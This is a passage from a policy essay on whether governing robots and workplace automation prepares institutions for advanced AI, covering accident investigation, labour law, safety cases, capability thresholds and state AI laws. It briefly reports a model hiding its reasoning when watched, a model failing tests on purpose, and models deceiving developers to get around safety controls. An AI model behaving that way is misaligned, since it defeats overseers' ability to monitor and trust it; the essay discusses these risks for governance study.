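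Future investigators may have less written reasoning to examine. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI described its newer model GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" and reported signs that it hid its reasoning when it knew someone was watching. He also said safety researchers had warned that technical changes in the model could make a similar investigation harder. If a model does more of its work without writing it down, the transcript will consist mostly of actions, and investigators will depend even more on being able to run the model. IEEE 7001 was designed for machines such as robots, but its separate rating for investigators would be useful here. A regulator could require developers to reach a certain level on that rating before using a model for risky work, rather than discovering gaps in the record after an accident.

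### From invitation to legal power

Arnold and Llerena, in Common Dreams, argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like this. They want Congress to create one, modeled on the NTSB, that can compel documents and testimony. To protect developers, they would allow investigations only after clearly defined events, keep some information confidential and give one agency priority.

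At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause, while METR's president, Chris Painter, called for more public disclosure of incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. The two proposals could work against each other, since a company that expects to pay for an accident may disclose less about it. In transport, separate bodies handle liability and investigation, so an injured person can sue while the NTSB investigates.

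Some later proposals would strengthen investigators' access. A framework that Senator Maria Cantwell released on 7 October would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). On 18 November, two members of the House introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the US cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would look for root causes and recommend improvements without assigning liability. It would have no enforcement power, and a majority of its members would have to approve each investigation.

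The proposed board has a discouraging precedent. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, also modelled on the NTSB, but it had no subpoena power, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A board created by statute would be harder to abolish.

These plans draw more on aviation than on robots, so they are weak evidence that governing robots prepared anyone for this work. The closest link is the NTSB, whose staff learned in Tempe how to reconstruct the decisions of a machine that used trained software. That experience would help a new AI board only if the board hired some of those people or asked them for advice, and the bill would place the board in a cybersecurity agency rather than the NTSB.

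Rehearsal may be a more useful lesson from robotics. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A staged incident could have revealed that gap beforehand, just as the exoskeleton trial revealed the need for a heartbeat. Developers could run such an exercise with outside investigators without waiting for Congress, then add to their logs whatever the investigators found missing.

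## Do rules on workplace automation create powers that later matter?

Labour law gives workers, unions and inspectors some say while an employer is still deciding how to automate, whereas accident investigators arrive after something has gone wrong. Much of this law applies to software as well as robots, so it is a plausible source of powers over advanced AI.

### What robots do to workers

Robots rarely kill people at work. Layne counted 41 US deaths between 1992 and 2017 by searching the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then reading each account to confirm that a robot was involved. In 78% of the deaths the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power, and in 59% somebody was maintaining it. Fences only protect people who stay outside them, and someone has to go in to clear a jam. The number of deaths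 hardly changed from one five-year period to the next, even though employers kept installing robots, so the risk per robot probably fell.

Less serious injuries from robots became less common in Ohio. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or no more than a week off work. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%. The state insurer covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers, so these figures leave out many people whose employers insure themselves.

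Counts of robot accidents can't show how many injuries robots prevent by taking over dangerous tasks. In *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) looked for that effect in injury records from about 80,000 US workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011, mostly in hazardous industries. Because the records did not show which workplaces had robots, they estimated each local area's exposure from its industry mix in 1990 and the national growth of robots in each industry. They also used robot adoption in Europe to predict American adoption, which helps separate the effect of robots from local events that might have changed both robot purchases and injuries.

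An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation) was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, a 16% drop from the average of 7.1. In manufacturing, the drop was 28%. These are rates per worker, so they would not fall just because robots had replaced people. But Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on injuries serious enough to keep people off work. Areas with more robots also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more days of poor mental health, which the researchers attribute to fear and pressure in the job market. They found no significant effect on mental health in Germany, where robots disrupted employment less.

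In warehouses, by contrast, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) explains that severe injuries, such as broken bones, made people miss work, while non-severe ones, such as sprains, often led to lighter duties. An earlier draft of the study covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

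The difference between factories and warehouses may come from the work that people still do. A factory robot often takes over a whole strenuous task, such as welding, while a warehouse robot brings the shelves to a worker, who still picks each item by hand.

*Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 US states and estimated that 10% more robot exposure reduces nonfatal injuries by 0.9% but raises fatal ones by 1.3%. It calculates that this meant 42 extra deaths a year between 1996 and 2010. Layne found fewer than two deaths a year that involved a robot, so if the estimate is right, robots must have caused nearly all of the extra deaths indirectly. Other differences between the states could also explain part of the result.

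None of these studies focuses on robots that run on general AI models. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after employers introduced AI-controlled robots, but there is no comparable estimate yet for those running on general models.

### Why minor injuries can rise

Warehouse workers risk falls and broken bones when they walk long distances and lift heavy loads, so a robot that does both prevents severe injuries. But the worker who used to walk between shelves now stands in one place and repeats the same movement. In online posts that researchers analysed, workers at robotic warehouses described the job as less exhausting, but some had to pick two or three times as many items an hour. If a worker goes from picking 100 items an hour to 250, a ten-hour shift includes 2,500 reaches instead of 1,000, with no walks in between to rest the shoulder.

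The timing of the injuries supports this explanation. Non-severe injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day and the winter holidays, when the pace of work increased but the robots were presumably about the same. An employer whose robots meet every machine-safety standard could still injure people by setting the pace too high. Employment statistics would not show the change either, for the reason Liu gives.

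Robotic warehouses can look more or less safe than others depending on which injuries people count. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, cites a union coalition's finding that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, a rate 54% higher than at its other sites. In documents from the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees US labour policy, an injury is serious if the worker misses work or moves to modified duty. If the union coalition used the same definition, its count includes many injuries that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe.

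Both findings could then be true. If severe injuries fall by 40% and non-severe ones rise by 77%, total injuries rise in any warehouse that starts with more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones. But a 54% increase in the total would require a warehouse to start with about four non-severe injuries for each severe one. The definitions may therefore explain why the union figure is an increase, but not fully explain why it is so large.

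Amazon reports that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time injuries than its other sites in 2022. The Senate HELP Committee accuses the company of manipulating injury data to make its warehouses look safer. Outsiders cannot resolve this disagreement without a legal right to see Amazon's records.

### Six powers over automation

California's Warehouse Quotas law, enacted in 2021, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing how many tasks they must do per hour and what discipline they face if they fall short. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5,901,700 over two warehouses, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas* (2024). That was $100 for each of 59,017 violations, 404 Media reports, and about five minutes of Amazon's revenue that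 year. The Labor Commissioner told reporters that her agency had contacted more than 1,000 employers and let those breaking the law correct their practices, but that Amazon "declined to engage" (KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*).

Amazon argued that it did not need a quota system because it used peer-to-peer evaluation. The commissioner replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. Amazon appealed, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff. The dispute shows a weakness in any rule that requires employers to disclose a number. If software judges workers against one another, the pace each worker must reach depends on how fast the others work, and the employer may never write down a fixed target.

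New York has a similar law and a similar dispute. On 3 November 2026 the state's labour department told unions and other complainants that it was investigating an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers. In *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*, Irizarry Aponte quotes a worker whose supervisors demanded 150 units an hour while managers called 250 the "new normal" in internal messages. Amazon replied that it complies with the law and doesn't use fixed quotas.

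Human review of automated decisions is a newer right. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and a worker who asks for a review of an important decision must get a written answer within two weeks. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. California adopted a law on firing by AI alone in September 2026, after its governor vetoed a bill on automated management in 2025. Both laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

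Courts have already decided what counts as human review under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had checked the decisions, but the court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic.

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives workers a say in new technology before it is introduced. Employees can elect a works council, which the employer must inform and consult about planned changes to work, including the use of AI. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI has been entitled to an outside expert at the employer's expense. The council has a stronger power, called co-determination, over technology that can monitor staff. The employer needs the council's agreement to use it, and if they cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral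 chair decides.

Co-determination depends on whether a technology lets the employer monitor staff, so it can miss important uses of AI. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The staff used private accounts, and the employer could not see what they did there. Most German workplaces also have no works council, although large ones usually do.

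A union can win firmer limits by bargaining. The contract between dockworkers and employers on the US East and Gulf coasts, which runs until September 2030, bars equipment that works with no human interaction but allows semi-automated cranes in return for job guarantees. The dockworkers won this contract after a three-day strike in October 2024 and months of further talks. They also police such limits themselves. Earlier in 2024, their union broke off negotiations because it found that a port in Alabama was processing lorries at an automated gate without union labour.

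Few workers can close half a country's ports, and many struggle to get their employer to bargain at all. In June 2026 a judge at the US National Labor Relations Board ordered Amazon to bargain with the Teamsters union at a San Francisco delivery centre. Campbell (2026), in *NLRB Judge Hits Amazon With Bargaining Order At SF Facility*, reports that the case may give the board's Republican majority a chance to rethink its standard for such orders.

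Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets inspectors enter a workplace at any reasonable time, copy documents and require people to answer questions, so they depend less on an employer's cooperation. Prosecutors cannot use those answers against the people who gave them, which encourages them to speak frankly, much as no-blame accident investigation does. An inspector can also order an activity to stop if it risks serious personal injury.

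The last power belongs to individual workers. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees who leave or refuse to return to a workplace because they reasonably believe it puts them in serious and imminent danger. It also protects those who take appropriate steps to shield themselves or others from such danger. Tribunals apply these conditions strictly. In 2022 the Court of Appeal ruled against a man who had stayed away from a large, spacious factory during the pandemic. His claim failed because he did not believe that the workplace itself put him in serious and imminent danger.

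### Taxing robots

A robot tax would discourage automation by making it more expensive. Employers pay payroll taxes on workers but can often deduct the cost of machines, so the tax system may encourage them to replace a worker with a robot that is barely more productive. A robot tax could correct this and raise money for people harmed by automation. It could also slow productivity growth, and lawmakers would have to define what counts as a robot.

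The economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) that the best tax rate on robots in the United States would be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also showed that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality grows. South Korea's 2017 measure, which commentators called the first robot tax, reduced an existing tax credit for investment in automation by up to two percentage points. Companies received a smaller subsidy but paid no tax on robots.

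Taxing robots would do little to prepare a government for advanced AI. The tax authority would gain a record of who owns robots, but a tax on a machine's value does not suit an AI model that its owner can copy for almost nothing.

### An AI company that automates its own research

An AI company might let its own systems write most of its code and choose and run experiments, while a shrinking research staff checks the results. The systems could then become more capable faster than anyone can test their safety. No court or regulator appears to have applied workplace law to this danger, so the answers below are inferences from the wording of the laws.

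| Power | Would it reach the company? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of quotas | No, because California's law covers only warehouses | It gives workers information but no power to stop anything |
| Human review | Possibly in California, if AI alone fires a researcher. The EU directive covers only platform work | Starting a risky experiment is not a decision about a worker |
| Consultation | Yes, at a German site with a works council | The council must keep trade secrets and has no say over sites abroad |
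| Bargaining | Only if the researchers unionise | US employers must bargain over the effects on jobs, but often not over core business decisions |
| Right of entry | Yes | US inspectors look for hazards to employees |
| Right to refuse | In principle, in Britain | The danger must be serious and imminent |

Most of these laws protect the company's own staff. If the company's research produced a model that helped criminals shut down a hospital's computers, patients might die even though no employee was at risk. An American safety inspector visiting the laboratory would have reason to examine the wiring and fire exits, but not the experiments.

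British safety law also requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks to health and safety, as far as is reasonably practicable. Prosecutors used this duty against the Science Museum in London over bacteria in its cooling system. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, although nobody had proved that a member of the public had inhaled the bacteria, because exposing people to a possible danger was enough. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police of breaching the same duty after officers shot an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

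On that reading, an inspector could arguably enter a London AI laboratory, question its researchers and stop an experiment that threatened public safety. The Health and Safety Executive is not known to have tried this. It would need staff who could judge such an experiment, and would have to persuade a tribunal if the company appealed. The duty would not cover a risk of purely financial damage.

The British right to refuse may also extend to protecting outsiders. In 1999 an appeal tribunal heard the case of a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and held that the "other persons" an employee may protect include the public. A researcher who refused to start a training run could cite that case, but she would struggle to show that the danger was imminent, because the model might cause no harm until months later, if ever.

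All six powers also depend on having workers in the right places, and automation can remove those workers. An inspector learns less from questioning staff if AI agents ran the experiment, and workers cannot refuse a dangerous task that the company has already given to a machine. AI researchers are scarce today, so they may have enough bargaining power to demand a contract clause requiring human approval of major training runs. They would lose much of that power as the company came to need them less, so they would have to negotiate the clause early, as the dockworkers did while ports still relied on them.

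Whistleblower law also lets staff warn people outside the company. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. They can go to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The law fills a gap, because ordinary whistleblower protection mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, and an AI company might create a serious danger without breaking any law.

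The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on more general laws. Whistleblowing also requires someone who sees what is happening and understands it, and a heavily automated laboratory would have fewer such people.

The warehouse quota law may offer the most useful idea, even though its text does not apply. Warehouse robots took over the walking and left people with a narrower, faster task. In an automated laboratory, people would probably be left to check the systems' work. If a researcher has to approve 40 changes an hour, she has 90 seconds for each. The company could still truthfully claim that a human had reviewed every change, but the review might be as symbolic as the one in the Uber case.

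A legislature could require AI developers to tell a regulator how many changes each reviewer approves per hour, how often reviewers reject a change, and what happens to reviewers who fall behind. The regulator could then test the reviewers by inserting known faults into the changes and counting how many they catch. After the dispute with Amazon, the drafters would know to cover rankings and informal targets as well as fixed quotas.

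## What were today's institutions for advanced AI built from?

If experience with robots, including driverless cars, prepares people to govern advanced AI, it should have influenced the institutions they have already built for advanced AI. The founding documents of these institutions often name the industry their designers had in mind. This evidence is imperfect, because drafters can borrow from an industry without saying so, or mention nuclear power mainly because it sounds serious.

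### Safety cases

A developer uses a safety case to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Britain began requiring them from offshore operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and from railway operators in 1994. Companies in such industries had traditionally followed detailed design rules, which critics thought gave them little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

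Engineers of driverless cars borrowed the method next. In 2020 UL, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The developer has to argue that the vehicle is safe, cover a long list of topics and have an independent assessor check the case. The developer must also choose measurements that can show whether an assumption in the case is wrong on the road. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design.

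Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took up safety cases in 2024. Its researchers helped write a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to assist a serious cyberattack. Buhl and colleagues mention that the driverless car industry uses safety cases, but they trace the method to energy, petrochemicals and transport.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, names only aviation and nuclear power as comparisons. It proposes that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced them.

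OpenAI proposes that several senior managers review each safety case and that any of them be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, has to satisfy an outside regulator. OpenAI borrowed the safety case without the legal power that backs it up in the nuclear industry.

### One claim for a robot and one for a model

A company that wants to run delivery robots on a university campus and a developer that wants to release an AI model to the public could each argue that its system is too weak to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument.

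| | Delivery robot | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The robot cannot seriously injure a pedestrian on campus | The model cannot shut down a hospital's network by itself |
| Argument | It is too light and slow for a collision to cause serious injury | Such an attack involves steps that the model cannot complete |
| Evidence | It weighs 30 kg when loaded, its motors cut out at 6 km/h, and crash-dummy tests at that speed stayed within injury limits | Skilled testers had it attempt those steps 200 times in a copy of a hospital network, and it always failed |
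| Defeating doubt | One path runs downhill, and the brakes could fail | The model may have recognised the test and failed on purpose |

If the path drops two metres and friction barely slows the robot, it could reach the bottom at about 23 km/h, with 15 times the energy it had in the dummy tests. The test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim. The company can repair its case by fitting a brake that engages when the power fails, or by limiting its scope to level paths.

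The AI developer has a harder problem, because another 200 attempts would have the same weakness. It could search the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, or train a copy to perform the steps as well as it can. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But a model may hide signs that it recognised a test, which makes recognition harder to check than the angle of a slope.

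A model can also become more capable after its developer writes the safety case, as people connect it to better tools. Buhl and colleagues' sample case allows for a year of such improvements and requires a new case if the model improves by more than that. It treats a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. No realistic number of tests could directly show that the risk is below that threshold, so the developer depends heavily on the argument in the case.

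A safety case can look convincing even when its argument is weak. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft had a safety case. An official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can give false assurance in this way and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

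### Developers' capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced policies based on such thresholds in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and METR has since counted twelve. Anthropic loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which match precautions to the danger of the organism, from open benches for harmless bacteria to sealed suits or cabinets for Ebola.

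Biosafety partly fits advanced AI, because a dangerous model, like a virus, can be stolen or escape and then multiply. But a laboratory usually knows which organism it will handle, while an AI developer may discover a model's abilities only during or after training.

Robot engineers already had a scale similar to Anthropic's in the performance levels of ISO 13849-1. Hourly failure rates make those levels precise, but nobody has such rates for a general model, so Anthropic would have had to leave them out if it had adapted the scale.

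In its latest proposal, OpenAI wants companies to agree on capability thresholds and to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross one. It suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, a measure that comes from language-model research and has no obvious counterpart in machine safety. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the figures the company has published.

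### Autonomy levels for AI agents

The clearest borrowing from robots is grading AI agents by how much they do without a person. SAE, an engineers' association, published its levels of driving automation in 2014. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car needs no driver within its stated conditions, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

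Researchers at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), hoped that their scales for AI would be useful in the same way as the levels of driving automation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The idea goes back further in robotics, where Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea machines.

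The driver of a level 3 car may have stopped paying attention by the time they have to take over. Similarly, a person who is asked to approve only certain steps of an agent's work may have lost track of what the agent is doing.

Automation levels describe how work is divided between human and machine, which is a poor guide to danger. A level 4 shuttle that drives slowly around a car park is safer than a level 2 car on a motorway, and an agent that sorts holiday photos unsupervised is safer than one that moves money with occasional approval. SAE partly addresses this by tying levels 3 and 4 to stated conditions, such as certain roads and weather. Agent levels would need similar limits on the tasks an agent may do and the systems it may access.

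The levels of driving automation also have legal consequences, unlike the levels of agent autonomy. America's road-safety regulator uses the driving levels to decide which crashes companies must report. California, New York and Illinois decide which AI developers to regulate mainly by company size and how much computing they use in training, and don't consider an agent's autonomy level.

### Incident reports and audits in state law

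California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the kinds of incident, including one with no precedent in robot accident reporting, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around safety controls. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

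The law was based partly on the work of an expert group convened by the governor. Anthropic credited the group with the "trust but verify" approach behind the law, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) says the group took its idea for incident reporting from fields such as the reporting of medical and equipment malfunctions. "Equipment" could include robots, but the link is weak. The group also drew lessons from the internet and energy, according to CDO Magazine, and from tobacco companies' concealment of cancer research, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *What makes good AI law part 2*. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), leaves out labour and the future of work, which is where much of the experience with robots comes from.

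California had a closer precedent in its own Department of Motor Vehicles, which since 2014 has required companies that test driverless cars to report any collision within ten days. In October 2023 the department suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise. SB 53 gives the department no role, although it had collected reports on autonomous software for a decade. Choosing an emergency office makes sense if the legislature was thinking of disasters.

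Researchers who design incident reporting for AI have also mostly looked outside robotics and workplace automation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites nuclear power, civil aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* draws on healthcare and transport, the closest either paper comes to robots.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, a frontier AI law, in July 2026. Most of it follows earlier laws in California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This is path dependence, but the template that spread from state to state was written for AI.

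Illinois mainly adds an annual audit by an independent third party for developers with revenue above $500 million. The requirement starts in January 2028 and has no equivalent in the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from developers' own reports to independent verification. Product regulators have long required such verification for riskier machines, but none of these law firms traces the audit to robots or any other industry.

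The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises one AI developer's plan for national regulation because the plan assumes that a new industry of private assessors will be built "from scratch" to carry out audits. It argues that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. Companies such as UL and Germany's TÜV firms already certify machines, so the new industry could hire some experienced staff. Those staff know how to question a manufacturer's evidence, but few have had to judge whether a model was concealing its abilities.

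### The White House accord and a planned standards body

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports its four layers. Each company will:

- monitor its models during training and use;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
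- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of seeing that problems are fixed.

The main provisions of the White House AI accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, don't mention any earlier industry. But they closely resemble the rules Congress set for American corporate finance after the Enron scandal, which required listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have independent audit committees. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) advise boards on the accord for the accountancy firm EY in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*.

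Financial auditors work from shared accounting rules, and a public body inspects the auditors of listed companies. The AI accord, by contrast, sets no common test method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One auditor could therefore pass a developer that another would have failed, and outsiders might never know.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, as Stan explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike FINRA, which answers to a federal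 regulator, the planned authority would have no government oversight. The companies had wanted government oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

### Where the designs came from

| Institution | Stated model | Link to robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Nuclear power, aviation and other safety-critical industries | Partial: driverless cars are one example among several |
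| Developers' capability thresholds | Biosafety levels, in Anthropic's policy | None stated |
| Autonomy levels for AI agents | SAE's driving levels | Direct |
| Incident reporting in SB 53 | Medical and equipment malfunction reports, in the work behind the law | At most indirect |
| Audits in SB 315 | None found | None found |
| White House accord | None in its main provisions, which resemble financial auditing | None found |
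| Planned standards authority | FINRA | None found |

The EU's AI Act has a stronger link to robot and workplace automation governance, since its drafters took much of its structure from product law that also covers machines. The American and company-run institutions directly borrowed only a vocabulary, which has no legal force.

Americans have mostly assigned AI to emergency offices, attorneys general, company boards and a planned industry body, rather than to bodies created for robots. This counts against the sceptics' fear that legislatures would hand AI to committees and agencies created for machines. Institutional designs could still become locked in, but so far the ones at risk come mainly from industries other than robotics.

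### Who works in them

People can bring experience from robotics to an institution even if its founding documents never mention it. The early leaders of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, came from other fields. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose engineers built the wooden test courses for robots, but Elizabeth Kelly had advised the White House on economic policy, Paul Christiano had researched AI alignment at OpenAI, and Elham Tabassi had worked on fingerprint recognition at the institute.

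Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, with advisers mainly from AI research and national security. ISO writes robot standards in one committee and AI standards in another, which it runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Experts can sit on both committees, but neither committee has to use the other's work.

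The people under consideration for the planned standards authority have a similar mix of backgrounds. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, METR's founder Beth Barnes and Christiano, among others. Some had not been approached. One candidate, Arati Prabhakar, headed the Pentagon's research agency when it held a competition for disaster-response robots, so she has overseen robotics research, though not robot regulation.

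Two other links are closer. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led California's expert group, runs research at Stanford that includes tests for household robots. Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where the Institute for Safe Autonomy studies how to show that robots and other autonomous systems are safe. Habli helped develop methods for making safety cases for such systems before he wrote about safety cases for advanced AI. His career is the best example here of how skills can transfer in the way supporters of preparation expect.

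These are mostly leaders and researchers whose careers are public. Nobody appears to have published a count of the inspectors, engineers or standards writers who have moved from robots to advanced AI, so a larger movement among junior staff could have gone unnoticed.

### Two explanations for the thin record

One explanation is that robot governance doesn't suit advanced AI. Anthropic had good reason to prefer biosafety levels, and European lawmakers chose not to apply their product-approval procedure to general-purpose models. California also passed over its motor vehicles department, which fits this explanation because the department had real powers and had used them.

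The other explanation is that robotics offered too little to borrow. Congress never created Calo's robotics commission, no agency has the job of investigating robot accidents in homes, and BS 8611 sets no pass-or-fail requirements for robots. It made sense for anyone looking for a proven inspectorate or reporting system to turn to aviation or nuclear power. The autonomy levels support this explanation, since AI researchers did borrow from robotics when it offered something mature and well known.

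The second explanation fits the record somewhat better. There is no clear case of a regulator abandoning a robot-derived method because it failed on a general model. Even in California, legislators may not have thought of driverless cars. Familiarity probably matters too. People borrow from fields they know, and concern about advanced AI has long overlapped with concern about engineered pandemics.

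This supports the preparatory argument only slightly. AI regulators might have borrowed more from robot institutions if those had been stronger, but nuclear power, aviation, medicine and finance supplied usable models anyway. It is unclear whether better robot institutions would have made anyone safer from advanced AI.

The drafting papers for SB 53 might help separate the two explanations by showing whether staff considered the driverless-car rules and why they didn't use them. If staff found that the rules could not handle software without a fixed location, that would support the sceptics. If the papers don't mention the rules at all, that would suggest neglect.

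A direct trial would be more informative. Researchers could plant flaws in the safety case for an AI model and give it to two groups of equally experienced reviewers, one using the list of topics in UL 4600 and the other using guidance from the nuclear industry. If the UL 4600 group found more of the flaws, robotics would have something useful that AI developers have so far overlooked. If it found fewer, developers would have good reason to keep borrowing from nuclear power.

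The Illinois audits could provide a natural version of this test, because some developers may hire firms that certify machines while others hire accountants or computer-security companies. If regulators record each auditor's background and any serious problems discovered later, they could see which kind of auditor misses the fewest. With so few developers, it would take several years of audits to tell a real difference from luck.

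## How long do institutions take, and is there time?

Governing robots can prepare a government for advanced AI only if the experience comes before dangerous systems arrive. A robot standard that comes later may still protect people from robots. Whether there is time to prepare depends on how long institutions take, which is fairly well documented, and on when advanced AI will arrive, where forecasts differ by more than 20 years.

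### Governance lag

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than laws and institutions adapt, so the gap between them grows. The legal scholar Gary Marchant described it in 2011. It concerns only speed, whereas the Collingridge dilemma also concerns what people know when they decide.

Liu applies the pacing problem to embodied AI. He defines governance lag as the delay and shortfall in capability between a measurable change in how companies deploy these robots and an institutional response that can deal with the consequences. He divides it into three lags.

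| Lag | What comes late | How to measure it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Officials' knowledge of where robots work and what they change | How often companies report, how old the data is, and what share of deployments it covers | Standard, periodic reports from large users, integrators and platform operators |
| Institutional | Action by regulators, competition authorities or training bodies | Time from a verified signal to a substantive response | Duties for each firm in the supply chain, in proportion to what it controls |
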